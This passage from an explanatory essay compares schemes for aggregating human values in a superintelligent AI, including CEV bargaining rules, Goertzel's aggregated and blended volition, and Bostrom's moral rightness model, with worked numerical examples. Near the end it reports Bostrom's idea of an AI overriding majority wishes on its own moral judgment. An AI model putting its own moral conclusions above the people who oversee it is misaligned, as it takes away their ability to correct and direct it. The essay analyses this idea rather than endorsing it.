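|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 6 | 0 | Units of equal size |
| Test of agreement | 0 | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 | Strong wishes against mild ones |
| Nash, idle baseline | 0.4 | 5.4 | 3 | No common unit, one bargainer per person |
| Nash, random dictator | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 | No common unit, equal chances of being dictator |

Each person's wishes are the same in all of these rows, so a designer who has extrapolated everyone perfectly can still end up with the project, the division, or nearly anything in between.

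### Making the numbers comparable

The sum needs a common unit that somebody has to choose, even though it looks like the simplest of these rules. One way is to rescale each person's numbers so that her best option scores 1 and her worst scores 0. When W and D are the only options, this turns the sum into a headcount, which W wins by 90 to 10 even though the ten care far more.

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, discusses variance voting, a related method for comparing ethical theories. It rescales the theories' scores so that each theory has the same variance across the options. Applied to people choosing between two options, it also amounts to counting how many people prefer each one.

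Rescaling can also make the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the AI adds a disaster to the list of options, worth −6 to each of the ninety and 0 to each of the ten. On the scale from 0 to 1, the ninety people's numbers now run from the disaster to W, a distance of 12, so the gap between W and D shrinks to one-twelfth. W still scores 90, but D scores 90 × 11/12 + 10 = 92.5. Adding the disaster therefore leads the AI to divide the resource. People who know everything a superintelligence knows would know of an enormous number of possible disasters, and the designers would need a reason for including some and not others.

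The AI could try to measure strength of feeling directly, as Arbital suggests for the person with circular tastes in pizza. But someone's wish for a forest to outlast them may be settled and important without producing much feeling, and this method would tend to undercount it.

### A parliament that pretends to draw lots

Bostrom first suggested his parliamentary model in 2009, for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. Arbital applies the idea to CEV, with delegates who represent extrapolated people instead of theories.

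The delegates must act as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This pretence gives small groups something to trade, because a group with ten votes in a hundred can bargain as if it had a 10% chance of getting its way.

In the example of W and D, the two groups want opposite things and have nothing to trade, so the ninety vote for the project and it wins outright. A second decision would give them something to trade. Suppose the parliament must also choose between X and Y. Each of the ninety prefers X by 4, and each of the ten prefers Y by 1. Without a deal, delegates expect a 90% chance of W and a 90% chance of X. The ten can offer to support X. Making X certain is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to each of the ninety, so they would accept a fall of up to 0.4 in the chance of W. Each of the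 ten loses 0.1 on the second decision, and a fall of more than 0.02 in the chance of W more than makes up for that. Both groups therefore gain from a deal that makes X certain and sets the chance of W between 0.5 and 0.88.

In Arbital's example of cruelty to animals, the minority would get its way through deals like this one. It would have to spend some of its bargaining strength to do so, which Arbital describes as fair.

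Holding a separate vote on each decision can produce an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cederborg points out this problem and therefore analyses a version in which the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build.

### One percent who want a hell

The pretend lottery that protects the ten can also give power to people who want to hurt others. In Cederborg's thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They sincerely want that punishment carried out and are not bluffing to get a better deal.

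Arbital gives a version with numbers. Heaven is worth 1 to ordinary people, nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. One percent of the population would create a hell for everyone but themselves. With a random dictator, the other 99% expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing, so their delegates would rather surrender every resource in the universe, which leaves them with 0, than face the lottery. The fanatics would lose an actual vote by 99 to 1, but the rules require the delegates to bargain as though the fanatics might win.

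If hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline falls below zero once the fanatics' share exceeds 1/(1 + h), so the 1% figure has no special importance. A reader who reviewed Cederborg's post suggests a case with cake, spanking and five people, one of whom is a sadist. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good, the other four would give up all their cake to avoid the lottery.

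A powerful AI could invent much worse hells. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the same 1% would bring the baseline down to 0.99 − 100 = −99.01. The others would then accept a guaranteed punishment 99 times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg describes a lesser punishment in which the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic to care about and tortures them all for a quadrillion years. The heretics' delegates will vote for this as long as the AI can imagine something sufficiently worse.

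In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to bargain from a random-dictator baseline. He wrote that anyone who cannot reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

The actual bargain could require people to give up less than the most they would surrender. Suppose the fanatics get nothing from other people's heaven but value owning the whole universe as much as they value hell. If value is proportional to resources, Nash's rule would give them only 2% of the universe. But if they value owning the universe only a hundredth as much as hell, they would give up their 1% chance only in exchange for all of it. So the less people care about anything besides hurting others, the more the parliament gives them.

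Removing the lottery would bring back the danger of Cederborg's 51% majority. Another option is to use the absence of any AI as the baseline. The fanatics could no longer count on a chance of creating hell, but everyone would gain a veto, since Nash's rule requires each person to do at least as well as the baseline. Cederborg points out that two people among billions could then block every agreement. It would be enough for each of them to regard everyone else as a heretic and to believe that an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI.

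His own rule, which ignores hostile wishes about a person unless that person approves of counting them, works better here. If the AI applies it before the bargaining starts, a fanatic who won the lottery could keep everything for himself but could not create a hell, so the others' baseline rises from −0.01 to 0.99.

Extrapolation might also change the fanatics. Some would give up their belief in heresy after learning more, and others might wish they were less cruel. But Cederborg's argument requires only a very few to remain fanatics, and extrapolating each person separately removes one of the likelier ways they would change, because they never spend time among the people they want to punish.

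### How much each person counts

So far, each person has had one vote. The commenter on Arbital who doubted that equal votes are the obvious arrangement doesn't think any other weighting is obvious either. A new world dictator who wanted to be fair could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could justifiably object to either choice.

The example of W and D shows how much the result depends on each person's share of influence. Let s be the share of total influence held by the ten people who dislike the project. Under the sum, they defeat it once s exceeds one-sixth. Under Nash's rule with an idle baseline, the chance of W is 1 − 6s, which is 0.4 when votes are equal and zero when s reaches one-sixth. So if the ten are somewhat richer than average, they can stop a project that everyone else wants. If they are poor and count for only 2%, the chance of W under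 Nash's rule rises to 0.88.

If an AI makes everyone very rich, the commenter thinks these shares will stop mattering for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and these compete for resources no matter how rich everyone becomes.

A different proposal groups people by culture. Sołoducha's *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* suggests replacing CEV with a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition". The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Its researchers sorted countries into three broad groups with somewhat different preferences. Sołoducha hopes that machines that respond to such differences could earn people's trust.

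Clusters suit decisions that can vary from place to place, like how a car behaves in Japan or Brazil. They help less when everyone must share one outcome, because the AI needs a rule for combining the clusters. If the ninety and the ten each form a cluster with equal weight, the ten have half the influence and the project fails under both the sum and Nash's rule. The speakers of a village language would be a tiny minority within any group of countries, so they gain only if the designers recognize them as a separate cluster. The Moral Machine recorded people's immediate answers, so its clusters might merge or split after extrapolation.

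The philosopher Adrià Moret proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which takes direct account of animals and possible digital minds as well as humans, because extrapolated humans might care too little about nonhuman suffering.

### Bargains between people who have drifted apart

Bargaining matters more if reflection makes people's values diverge. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect this to happen often. They explain why in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who cares only about pleasure might choose constant bliss with hardly any wishes left, while someone who cares about fulfilling wishes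 would see little point in such a life.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers toward the same destination, but shared facts and good arguments presumably would to some extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a demanding standard by asking whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future. CEV could act on much less agreement, such as a shared wish to prevent a plague.

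Trade can help when people don't agree. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, and a smaller group wants to create as much well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get almost everything they want. Groups can also share resources. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AIs could find many such deals and enforce them with unbreakable contracts.

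The deals become harder when people's values look alike. Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably make a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods with the same act. Bargains are also difficult between people who always want more, such as those who value a second galaxy devoted to their cause as much as the first. If each has a very specific use in mind for the galaxies, they may do no better by cooperating than by keeping their own shares.

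Speakers of a small language do well by this standard. Keeping their language alive would use a tiny part of what a superintelligence could provide and would hardly interfere with anyone else's plans. They might secure it by giving up a claim to a distant galaxy they have no use for. A majority vote offers less protection because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, a majority could ban activities that matter a great deal to a minority and little to anyone else.

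Threats could spoil these bargains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, Alice has no wish to carry out her threat, but Bob may still give in. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy most of the future's value. They are not sure everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats.

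The timing of the negotiation matters too. While people are still fairly poor, many will settle for a modest amount of whatever they want most. Once they are very rich, some will want more of the universe in proportion to its size, which makes their wishes much harder to satisfy together. Tarleton's version puts the negotiation after everyone has finished reflecting, and by then the villagers' neighbors may want all the land.

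## Goertzel's aggregated and blended volition

An AI could instead skip the reflection and start from the goals and beliefs that people have now. Ben Goertzel proposed this scheme, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), in a 2010 blog post of the same name. A CAV-based AI looks for one consistent and compact set of goals and beliefs that lies close to those of the whole population. Unlike schemes that extrapolate each person alone, CAV extrapolates nobody, though both take in people one by one and produce a single answer for everybody. In the earlier notation, the AI works directly on v₁, v₂, …, vₙ without applying the operator E.

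### Fred and Susie

Goertzel explains his objection to extrapolation by rewriting Yudkowsky's story about Fred, who wants to murder Steve. In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie and says this is because she is smart and sexy. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. An AI that could inspect his mind would find that Susie reminds him of his mother and that his stated reasons are rationalizations. Without that attraction, he would reject the marriage and be disgusted that he had wanted it. The reasoning that removed the murder from Fred's volition therefore removes the marriage too.

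Goertzel would be "extremely wary" of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him and told him it was what he really wanted. He uses "volition" to mean what a person chooses, so Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

The murder example makes extrapolation look better than it should, because we would want to stop Fred whatever his deeper wishes were. The wedding example is a fairer test because it has no victim. But it counts more against an AI that gives each person his own extrapolated wish than against CEV, which acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, since few people would have any wish about Fred's wedding.

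Goertzel also points out that an AI faced with many possible future Freds would need to choose how to average them. That choice might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. The present Fred might not accept any of these future Freds as himself.

CAV needs a different way from CEV to exclude murderous wishes. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives the example of Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out the killing because of Bob's aspiration. CAV would leave it out because presumably few people share the wish, and it doesn't fit into a compact and consistent model of human values.

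CAV and CEV both remove a rare hatred, but they can differ about a common one. If most people wanted the Martians dead and had no contradictory beliefs, CAV would have little reason to drop the goal. CEV might still drop it if those people wished they were less hateful. If the ancient Greeks had built a machine using CAV, it would have adopted their enthusiasm for glorious death. Goertzel accepts that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV. He expects the aggregate to change as people do, though an AI acting on their present values would also influence their children's values.

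### The search for one set

Goertzel calls a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs" (plural "gobses"). He combines the two because the meaning of a goal usually depends on the person's beliefs. For example, two villagers may both want to protect their language, but one believes television threatens it and the other believes the school does. A person can hold several gobses to different degrees, and none of them has to be consistent.

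The AI also needs a metric, which measures the distance between any two gobses. It then searches for a gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the population's gobses, and the amount of evidence for its beliefs. One way to combine them is to give each candidate g a weighted score:

S(g) = w₁ × consistency + w₂ × compactness + w₃ × average similarity + w₄ × evidence

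Goertzel leaves several free parameters for the designers to settle:

- how to average the similarities
- which model of computation to use when measuring compactness
- which system of logic to use when testing consistency
- how to measure evidence
- whether to weight the criteria, and by how much, or to look for a Pareto optimum (a set that can't do better on one criterion without doing worse on another)
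- which algorithm to use for the search

Some of these sound like technical details, but they can decide whose values count. Suppose ninety-nine people give the village language a weight of 0, one person gives it 1, and the AI wants a weight x close to all of them. If it minimizes the average distance, it chooses 0. Goertzel mentions that designers could use a p'th-power average instead, which raises each distance to a power p before averaging. The AI then minimizes

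99xᵖ + (1 − x)ᵖ

The best x is 0.01 when p = 2 and about 0.375 when p = 10, and it approaches 0.5 as p grows. Depending on p, the one speaker can have anywhere from no influence to nearly as much as everyone else combined.

Goertzel considers this freedom "a feature not a bug". He sees CAV as a general approach that thoughtful people or AIs could use to produce a family of goal sets, and he expects them to argue about the parameters. He suspects that CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone stated it precisely. He may be right, but people who disagree about values will probably also disagree about parameters that favor some values over others, and they would need some other procedure to settle that disagreement.

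People may also disagree about the metric. Goertzel suggests choosing one that is compact and close on average to the metrics people already use, which he expects to differ less than their gobses do. This requires a default way to compare metrics, and he thinks going any further would be overkill. The designers therefore have to make at least one choice not derived from the population.

Goertzel prefers a direct search to gradual correction because of experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system. When he corrected an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very different from the original, even though a similar consistent set existed. For example, suppose someone accepts that a implies b, b implies c, c implies d, and d implies e. She believes a, b, c and d but denies e. She could become consistent by changing just one belief and accepting e. But if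 she gives up d instead, she also has to give up c, then b, then a.

Goertzel suggests that CEV might drift in a similar way, although he admits that the two processes differ. The comparison also assumes that the nearest consistent set of beliefs is the best one, but someone who gives up four beliefs may have discovered that all four were false.

CAV can include a little reflection. Goertzel suggests comparing candidates with the gobses people display in a reflective frame of mind, to exclude views they express in a rage. He also wants to teach people to reflect more before the AI measures their views. In both cases, the AI still uses views people actually hold and doesn't predict new ones.

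### Three villagers and a school

Three villagers are considering whether to build a school that would teach in their language. Claim a is that the language will die without the school, and claim b is that the village can afford it. Together, the claims are an argument for building it.

| | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | yes | yes | yes |
| Tomas | yes | no | no |
| Lin | no | yes | no |
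| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each villager is consistent, but the majority accepts a and accepts b while denying "a and b". If the distance between two sets is the number of answers on which they differ, the majority view is at a distance of 1 from each person, or 3 in total. No other set is as close. The consistent sets compare as follows:

| Consistent set | Mara | Tomas | Lin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
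| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sets tie at 4. A p'th-power average cannot break the tie, because each set has the same three distances in a different order. Evidence could break it. If similar villages have lost their languages without a school, and this village is deeply in debt, the AI should choose "yes, no, no". Compactness might favor "yes, yes, yes", because it can be shortened to "yes to everything", but that depends on the notation.

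Each tied set exactly matches one villager's existing beliefs. The AI would therefore adopt all of Mara's, Tomas's or Lin's views and overrule each of the other two villagers on two questions. In larger groups, the winning set might not match anyone's views.

The AI could also choose the majority view if consistency is only one of four criteria. The majority view's distance is one unit lower, so if the sets are otherwise equal, the AI will choose it whenever the penalty for this contradiction is less than one unit. The AI would then accept each of the two reasons for the school but deny that both are true.

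Christian List, who worked on the Deliberative Polls, and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that it affects many procedures besides majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all individuals alike, and decide every claim in the same way, based only on people's views of that claim. When the claims are connected as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent result.

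CAV avoids this result by judging whole sets, so people's views about a can affect the AI's answer about "a and b". Committees can do something similar by voting on a and b separately and accepting whatever follows from those votes. The villagers would then build the school, even though two of the three reject the case for it.

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue from this that an organized group can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that differ from its members'. A court or a company has to give reasons and keep its commitments, so it needs consistent judgments over time. It will sometimes have to accept a conclusion that most of its members reject, so nobody can infer its view on a question from its members' views on that same question. List and Pettit don't think this requires a mysterious group mind, since the group's judgments still depend on its members'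 attitudes and on how they organize themselves. They also don't conclude that a group's interests matter apart from the interests of individuals.

CAV would not by itself turn humanity into an agent of this kind. An AI that calculates a compact set from the villagers' answers has only produced a view about the villagers. If the villagers adopted a procedure, acted on its results and corrected it when it went wrong, the results could become the village's own view.

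### What a tidy set leaves out

CAV's preference for consistency assumes that contradictions are faults. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents the opposite view, that inconsistent values make organisms more adaptable and robust because competing concerns prevent any one of them from leading to an extreme. This is a good reason to keep competing values, but competing values don't have to contradict each other. Someone can value both liberty and safety and give up some of one for the other. This becomes a logical contradiction only if they hold that each must always come first. CAV could remove that contradiction and keep both values.

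Compactness may be the greater danger, because each additional goal makes the set longer. A goal that only a few thousand people share adds very little to average similarity, so the AI may drop it to keep the set short. But a general principle that communities may keep their own languages is short, covers thousands of cases, and might appeal to people who have never heard of this village. Compactness could therefore favor the principle over a long list of particular languages.

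Ed Porter, commenting on Goertzel's post, thought that a minority's very important wish should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one, and that a healthy variety of goals might be valuable in itself. Goertzel agreed that these issues mattered and left them for a longer account.

### Blending instead of averaging

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt suggest the name coherent blended volition (CBV) because people too easily took coherent aggregated volition (CAV) to mean an average of different views. The mistake is understandable, since one of CAV's criteria is average similarity, but the AI averages how close people's views are to a result, not the views themselves.

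The word "blended" comes from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who study how people combine ideas. One of their best-known examples is a riddle about a monk who climbs a mountain from dawn to sunset, stays there for a few days, and then walks down the same path from dawn to sunset. Is there a place on the path that he passes at the same time of day on both journeys? One way to solve it is to imagine two monks making the journeys on the same day. They must meet somewhere, and that is the place. The two journeys share a simple frame, in which a man walks a path in a day. One contributes the climb and the other the descent. The blend combines them and adds the meeting, which is in neither of the original journeys.

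*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) includes a blending task with the same parts. Its instructions call for a shared frame, properties from each idea, and properties that belong only to the blend. They rule out frames as empty as "both exist". In one example, a "liquid franchise" combines democracy, which allocates votes, with banking, which allocates credit.

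A school can illustrate the difference between a blend and an average. Suppose half the parents want lessons in the village language and half want them in the national language. An average might give each language half the timetable. Under a blend, the pupils might translate the village's stories and publish them in both languages. Neither group asked for this, but each might recognize in it what it cared about.

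In CBV, people do the blending themselves. Goertzel and Pitt model this on a method from Adam Kahane's book *Solving Tough Problems*, and they credit the method with helping to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People with opposing views work out possible futures together in great detail. They get to know each other, discussing concrete situations weakens some of their abstract convictions, and they may think of combinations that nobody would have reached alone. South Africa's transition had many other causes, so it is hard to tell how much the method contributed.

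To do this for humanity, Goertzel and Pitt want new internet tools. They complain that existing ones bring like-minded people together, favor short messages, and show users what they already find comfortable. An AI could moderate discussions and run a large version of the Delphi method, in which a facilitator summarizes the views of anonymous experts and sends the disagreements back for another round. For routine decisions, an AI might rely on a profile of each person's beliefs, as long as people could step in on contentious issues. An AI that moderates discussions and summarizes everyone's views would have a good deal of power over the result.

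### How much extrapolation comes back

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that their process may involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation as CEV. Participants would learn new facts, spend longer thinking about the future, and influence each other, as in Yudkowsky's clause about growing up farther together. CBV is therefore closer to joint extrapolation than CAV is, although in CBV real people go through these changes.

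This answers the worry about Fred. A long conversation might convince him that he wants to marry Susie for the wrong reasons, but he would be changing his own mind, and he could refuse to. But a real process can't give him fifty years of growing up before the AI has to act. It also brings back the problem of Ruth and Ivan, because a stubborn participant can pull everyone else toward her view.

Most people would not take part in the blending. Goertzel and Pitt say that few people have the time or desire to study the details of public policy, and a set of values for all humanity would take far more work. The few who did take part might come to trust each other and see the point of the result, but billions of others would see only the final text. Someone would then have to either persuade the others or predict what they would have said if they had been there, and predicting it would again be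 extrapolation by software.

### Would anyone object?

LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* presents the blend as a solution "with which no human would disagree". The 2012 paper requires only that everybody agree that the blend captures enough of the essence of their own view, which allows people to dislike parts of it. Even this weaker condition is very demanding. If only one person in a million refused, a population of eight billion would include about eight thousand objectors.

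The three villagers show that the condition can fail even in a small group of reasonable people. Suppose each of them accepts any set that matches at least two of their three answers and rejects the rest. The only set all three would accept is the majority view, "yes, yes, no", which is inconsistent, so the AI can't coherently believe it. Every consistent set differs from somebody's view on at least two answers, so somebody would reject it.

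People might get around this by talking and changing the options. Parents could take turns teaching in their homes, which would cost almost nothing, so it would matter less whether the village can afford a school. This is the best argument for blending, because an algorithm that only compares yes-or-no answers would never find the new plan. Blending works when people care about something that several plans could provide.

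Some people value something that a blend would remove. A speaker who values her language because it has stayed free of outside influence would lose this in any mixture, however elegant. No blend could be acceptable to both Cederborg's fanatics, who insist on punishing heretics, and the heretics themselves. Participants could also agree on wording so vague that nobody objects, such as a promise to respect every way of life, but it would give the AI very little guidance.

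In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Goertzel himself wrote that since people can't agree on what is good now, it would be foolish to expect them to agree about a world transformed by technology. He proposed instead the principle of maximizing happiness, growth and choice. When two beings want incompatible things, it favors the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth overall. By 2010 he was more hopeful, and replied to Porter that common human gobses are very similar compared with all possible gobses. That may be true, but people still fight wars over the differences that remain.

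Goertzel and Pitt criticize CEV for assuming that extrapolated wishes will cohere, and say there is no strong reason to expect it. But Yudkowsky allows that they may not, and would then have the AI stop. CBV needs a similar answer for the case where people talk for years and some still refuse to agree. Either each person has a veto, or the others need a rule for going ahead without those who refuse, which brings back the choice of a baseline for bargaining.

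### Cox's case for dialogue

John Gray Cox took up Goertzel and Pitt's general aim of making friendly AI more likely. In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation* (2015), he argues that ethics should work more like a negotiation than like a judge applying principles to a case. His example comes from a Harvard class taught by the philosopher Michael Sandel. A doctor has four patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy fifth patient whose organs could save them. One student suggested using the organs of one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. Sandel found the idea interesting but said it spoiled the point of the example. Cox thinks teachers should encourage this kind of answer, because the student looked for another option instead of accepting the dilemma.

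Cox argues that an algorithm run by one party alone can't replace this kind of reasoning, because people who negotiate revise what they think their interests are, which options exist, and how to judge those options. He thinks an AI could learn to take part in such discussions. He mentions neither CAV nor CBV, but CAV is the kind of calculation he rejects, and CBV fits his view well.

He would also replace the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule", under which we treat others as they want us to treat them. It is often hard to imagine what someone very different from us wants, so the best way to find out is usually to ask. The rule distinguishes Fred's plan to kill Steve from his plan to marry Susie without extrapolating Fred's volition, because Steve does not want to be killed and Susie may well want to marry Fred.

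Cox calls the rule a guideline because people's wishes about how others should treat them can conflict. He also warns that negotiators may agree on something that harms people who are absent, so they should consider those people too. He considers a decision more objective the more sides of a question it takes into account.

A discussion gives weaker parties little protection if the stronger one doesn't need their agreement. Cox himself recalls the Athenians, who told the people of Melos that the strong take what they can. He hopes that an AI will have a stake in human life if it grows up working with people in as many of the world's more than six thousand languages as possible. A small language might then have a powerful ally that it would not have gained through a vote. But an AI can use a language every day without caring whether it survives, as many people do.

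### Goertzel in 2025 and after

Goertzel's recent work focuses more on who builds and governs AI than on how to calculate humanity's goals. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, from October 2025, replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In it, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities like a human's, is less likely to have narrow and destructive goals if thousands or millions of different people help to build and govern it. He does not mention CAV or CBV there, but he shows the same preference for broad participation.

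In a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Goertzel describes human values as self-contradictory and always changing. He thinks an AGI's values could be more coherent, but should also keep evolving as the AGI and people influence each other. This combines the coherence emphasized in CAV with the continuing exchange proposed in CBV.

The abstract of his SoCal Linux Expo talk, *The Path to Robust deAGI*, outlines a more specific governance plan for a decentralized system with "diversity of values" built into it. The system would use a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls) for governance and tokens to help with coordination. If votes depended on how many tokens people held, rich investors could easily outvote the speakers of a small language, even if the software were completely open.

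Goertzel also hopes that superintelligent AIs will tend to become compassionate even if they start out "kind of nasty". If that were true, designers' initial choice between an average, a blend and an extrapolation would matter much less. But he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had tried to convince himself that AIs would tend to develop this way and had not yet succeeded.

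## Bostrom's moral rightness and moral permissibility

Goertzel hopes that advanced AIs will become compassionate by themselves, whereas Bostrom has considered having designers give them the goal of being good. In his moral rightness (MR) model, the AI uses its superior judgment to find out what is morally right, and does it. In his milder moral permissibility (MP) model, the AI does what humanity's CEV would prefer, but chooses only among morally permissible actions. He describes both models in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), *Choosing the criteria for choosing*.

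Bostrom described the idea behind MR earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. But a superintelligence that thinks well about ethics may not act well, just as a con artist may understand honesty perfectly and still deceive people. MR would give the superintelligence a motive to do what it judges to be right.

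CEV, bargaining between extrapolated individuals and Goertzel's aggregation all derive a decision from what people want or believe. MR instead treats people's wishes as facts about the world, which the AI considers only as far as they matter morally. If it is right to give people what they want, the AI will do so, weighting their wishes however is right. If only pleasure matters, a wish counts only for the pleasure that fulfilling it brings. An MR AI might save a village language although nobody had asked it to, or let the language die although every speaker wanted to keep it.

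Under MR, the designers also do not have to pick a moral theory or settle its details, because the AI does this. In a survey that Bostrom cites, 25.9% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward deontology (an ethics of duties), 23.6% toward consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18.2% toward virtue ethics. No theory has a majority, so he concludes that most philosophers must be wrong. Even someone certain that only pleasure matters would still have to decide whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one, and what to do about tiny chances of enormous pleasures.

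### Choices the designers no longer make

Anyone who builds CEV must decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Bostrom asks about embryos, people with severe dementia, people not yet born, and split-brain patients, who might get one share or two. He also worries that because CEV acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous group could block protection for animals or digital minds. Designers of CEV must also decide how much agreement the AI needs, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, and whom the extrapolated people grow up with. An MR AI doesn't require any of these decisions, and it doesn't stop when people's wishes diverge.

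An MR AI could also refuse to do something most people want. If slavery is wrong, it won't let the 90% in Arbital's example own artificial minds as slaves, and its designers won't need a series of votes to stop them. Bostrom compares goodness in human nature to a precious metal in ore that CEV refines, but nobody knows whether the main product will be "shining virtue, indifferent slag, or toxic sludge".

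The AI may still have to make some of the choices that its designers no longer make. If it concludes that it ought to respect what people would want after reflection, it has to decide whether Ruth and Ivan reflect together or apart, and how readily each gives way. It can decide correctly only if morality is precise enough to determine the answers.

The AI may also have to combine moral theories. In a note, Bostrom points out that it isn't always appropriate to follow the theory most likely to be true. For example, an AI might give 60% probability to a theory on which letting the village language die is slightly better, by 1 unit, and 40% to a theory on which it is a grave wrong, worse by 100 units. If the units are comparable, letting it die has an expected value of

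0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−100) = −39.4

The AI should therefore save the language, although letting it disappear is better under the more likely theory. But comparing units between theories is as hard as comparing them between people. The AI still needs a combination rule until it is certain about ethics.

### When "right" has no clear meaning, or nothing is right

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what "morally right" means, and an AI that got the meaning wrong could do terrible things. Bostrom doubts that this puts MR at much of a disadvantage to CEV, because programmers can't yet write CEV's "more the people we wished we were" in code either. He thinks that in both cases the AI might first learn natural language about as well as an adult and then use that ability to understand the instruction. He adds that any good account of rightness should explain how ordinary people come to have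 some idea of it.

A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a discussion post for readers of the book, is less confident. People test moral theories against gut feelings about repugnant conclusions, and those feelings come from our evolutionary history. An AI without them might have no starting point. Bostrom suggests that it could reverse-engineer human moral thinking, then run a similar process faster and with better information. This would provide a starting point, but the process would look a lot like extrapolation, and the AI would need some way to tell human moral insight from prejudice.

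Bostrom also suggests telling the AI to interpret the MR instruction charitably, and to revise it as we would have if we had thought more carefully. Grace doubts that a specific meaning lies behind every vague command. She thinks it more likely that there is something the speaker would try to mean after much more thought, and that finding it would involve a general investigation of human values like the one in CEV. So the more an MR AI relies on the charitable clause, the less it differs from an AI that extrapolates its designers' volition.

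There may also be no moral truth to find. In the same survey, 56.4% of philosophers leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 27.7% leaned against it. Bostrom therefore gives the AI instructions for this and several other awkward cases:

| What the AI concludes | What it could do |
|---|---|
| There are no suitable moral truths that hold for everyone | Carry out CEV instead, or shut down |
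| Several actions are right | Take the morally best, or the one that humanity's CEV prefers |
| Some actions are better than others, but there is no line between right and wrong | Take one of the best |
| Every action has a better alternative, without end | Take one astronomically better than any human would have chosen, if it can |
| Its creators were wrong to build it | Shut down |

He would start cautiously, and let the AI act on moral rightness only in the cases that its designers fully understand.

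These fallbacks make MR less dangerous, but they also reduce its advantages. The AI abandons the search for moral truth once it thinks the probability that there is none has reached some threshold, which somebody has to choose. With a threshold of 25%, an AI as doubtful as the surveyed philosophers would give up, and with a threshold of 30% it would carry on. If it then turns to CEV, the designers must already have decided whose wishes to extrapolate and how much agreement to require. Shutting down avoids those decisions but leaves the next team free to build something worse. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that he is inclined to believe no objective morality exists, and for anyone who agrees with him, choosing MR mostly means choosing the fallback.

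### What permissibility leaves open

Even if an MR AI works as intended, it might do something that we would reject if we were wiser and better informed. Bostrom calls this an essential feature of the model, "not an accidental bug", and warns that it could be extremely harmful to us. MP is his attempt to make the moral requirement less demanding. An MP AI follows humanity's CEV within moral limits.

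How much room this leaves depends on which ethical theory is true. Hedonistic consequentialism is the view that an action is permissible only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. A looser ethics might forbid only a few things, such as killing or enslaving anyone. Suppose the AI must choose among four plans:

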